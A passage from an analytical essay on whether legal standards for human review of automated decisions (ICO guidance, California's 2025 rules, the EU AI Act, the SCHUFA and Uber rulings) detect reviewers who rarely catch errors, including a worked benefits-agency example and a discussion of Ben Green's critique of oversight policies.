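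This is a good reason to be wary of surveys about oversight. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organizations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. The manager in the recruitment example might well have given the same answers.

The ban on relying on spot checks makes sense because each person has a right to protection, and checking a sample doesn't protect the people outside it. But carefully rechecking a random sample is one of the best ways to find out what reviewers miss. An organization that can't properly review every case might do better to admit that its decisions are automated, provide the safeguards, and have its reviewers work on samples and challenges. This would be more honest than giving each case a few seconds, but it would help only if people contested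 wrong decisions, and Cigna expected just 5% of patients to appeal.

In an audit toolkit, the ICO comes closest to asking for a test of reviewers. The ICO's *Human review* expects organizations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and adequate training, and to log overrides with reasons. It also suggests "mystery shopping", which means deliberately giving reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. This resembles planting errors, but it is only an option to consider. The toolkit also expects target accuracy rates, but for the AI's outputs, not the reviewers' decisions.

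The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance on automated decisions will inform a statutory code of practice. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

### California's definition

The California Privacy Protection Agency completed its rules on automated decisions in September 2025. They cover significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and businesses that already automate these must comply by January 1, 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. For involvement to count, a person must:

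- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyze the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

Requiring analysis improves on requiring only authority and competence, because it describes work the reviewer must do in each case. Someone who signed a batch of unread files would not meet this definition, though California already had a separate rule for insurers' doctors. But the definition covers how the reviewer works, not how often the analysis finds an error.

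An earlier draft of the rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, for example when its output is a key factor in the decision. This was similar to the approach in the SCHUFA judgment. The agency dropped this wording, so a business can now avoid the rules by adding a reviewer who meets the three requirements, even if the reviewer nearly always agrees with the software.

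### A reviewer who passes and catches almost nothing

Suppose software at a benefits agency proposes 1,000 refusals, 100 of them wrong. A suitably trained officer spends 15 minutes on each, reads the file and records a reason for every decision. The officer overturns 50 refusals but has no real ability to recognize the wrong ones, so only about five of those 50 refusals were wrong. A colleague also overturns 50 refusals, all of them among the 100 wrong ones.

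Both officers have time, training and authority, and both agree with the software 95% of the time. Their logs contain the same number of overrides. But the first officer leaves about 95 people with a wrong refusal, and the second leaves 50. Only planted errors or an independent recheck would reveal this difference.

| Standard | What it examines | Would it expose the first officer? |
|---|---|---|
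| EU regulators' guidelines on Article 22 | Authority, competence and use of the relevant data | Unlikely |
| SCHUFA judgment | How strongly the outcome depends on the score | No; both officers follow the software equally often |
| Uber ruling | Evidence that people influenced the decision | Probably not, especially if the officer interviews claimants |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | System design; the reviewer's competence, training, authority and support | Only if authorities read "effectively" as requiring a test |
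| ICO draft guidance | Five criteria, applied to every decision | Unlikely; the toolkit's optional "mystery shopping" might |
| California rules | Knowledge, analysis and authority | Unlikely |

A regulator could reasonably argue that the first officer lacks competence, since a competent reviewer would find more than one error in 20. But regulators usually have to judge competence from qualifications and training records, which would look fine here, and none of these laws requires the agency to collect better evidence. The standards work much better for identifying reviewers who don't look at the cases, such as the hiring manager who glanced at the red candidates.

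An agency that voluntarily measured its officers' catch rate could still benefit in court. Uber lost partly because it had no evidence of what its team contributed, and a measured catch rate would be much stronger evidence than a written protocol. But a poor rate could hurt the organization, which may be one reason few would publish theirs.

### Rules for the first months of use

None of these laws requires stricter human review in the first months of ordinary use. The AI Act comes closest in Article 60, which covers tests of some high-risk systems under real conditions before they go on the market. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The test can last six months and can be extended once for another six. These conditions end with the test. Once the system is on sale, the provider must monitor its performance for as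 long as it is in use, but this duty is no heavier at the start.

A deployer could argue that Article 14 already calls for more review early on, because oversight has to match the risk and a new system's errors are largely unknown. That argument is sensible, but the Act doesn't say so explicitly. The new dates weaken it further in practice. A company that starts using a hiring tool in January 2027 will have used it for 11 months before the oversight duties apply to anyone, and many of the tool's unexpected errors will have appeared by then.

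EU and UK data protection law and California's rules require an assessment before some risky processing begins. The assessment can lead an organization to plan its review, but these laws don't set how much review a new system needs or when the organization may reduce it. Utah's pilot went further than these laws in one respect, because its contract requires full review at the start.

### Green's case against oversight rules

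The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argues that rules like these can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some emphasize that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require human input to be meaningful. His argument has two steps:

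1. People mostly cannot do what the policies assume. They have difficulty judging how good an algorithm's advice is, they defer to wrong advice, and when they override it they often make the decision worse. Training and explanations have not reliably solved this.
2. The policies therefore legitimize flawed systems. An agency can adopt a controversial algorithm by promising that a person will have the final say. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency or the vendor can blame the official who failed to stop it.

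Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, and show by experiment that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. If the evidence showed that people could not oversee the algorithm, the agency could not rely on oversight as a safeguard.

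One reply is that the first step is too pessimistic. For example, child welfare staff in Allegheny County resisted many faulty risk scores. But this doesn't count against Green's remedy, because an agency has more reason to test its own oversight if oversight works in some offices and fails in others.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that human involvement has purposes besides catching errors. A person may be there to treat someone with dignity, take responsibility or slow down a process that should not be hurried. A driver accused of fraud has a reasonable interest in being heard by a person, even if software would be right more often. This is a good argument for interviews and appeals, but a weak one for relying on reviewers to prevent harm. An agency that wants a reviewer for the sake of dignity should state that purpose and find another way to control errors.

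Evidence can also be expensive and slow to collect, and people may suffer from worse decisions while an agency waits for it. Agencies have often never tested their existing human process this way, so it seems unfair to demand near-perfect results from the new one. A fair test would compare the AI and its reviewers with whatever the agency would otherwise do. A small agency might lack the staff to run experiments, though it could use a provider's results if its own reviewers worked under similar conditions.

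The most serious difficulty with Green's requirement is that some of the evidence can't exist before a system is in use. Before launch, an agency can plant errors in old cases and see whether its staff detect them, which is enough to reject a design that plainly fails. But it can't know how the staff will perform after months of mostly correct outputs, or which new kinds of error will appear. The requirement would therefore work better in two stages, with a test before launch that is repeated during early deployment, and permission to continue would depend on the second result.

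Green is right about what the rules leave out, but this does not justify abolishing them. Without Article 22, Uber would not have had to show the Amsterdam court what its risk team did. Green's proposal concerns government agencies, so it would not cover companies such as Uber. A simpler reform would keep the tests of authority and competence and add a duty to measure whether reviewers catch errors, at least where a wrong decision could deprive someone of their income, home or health.
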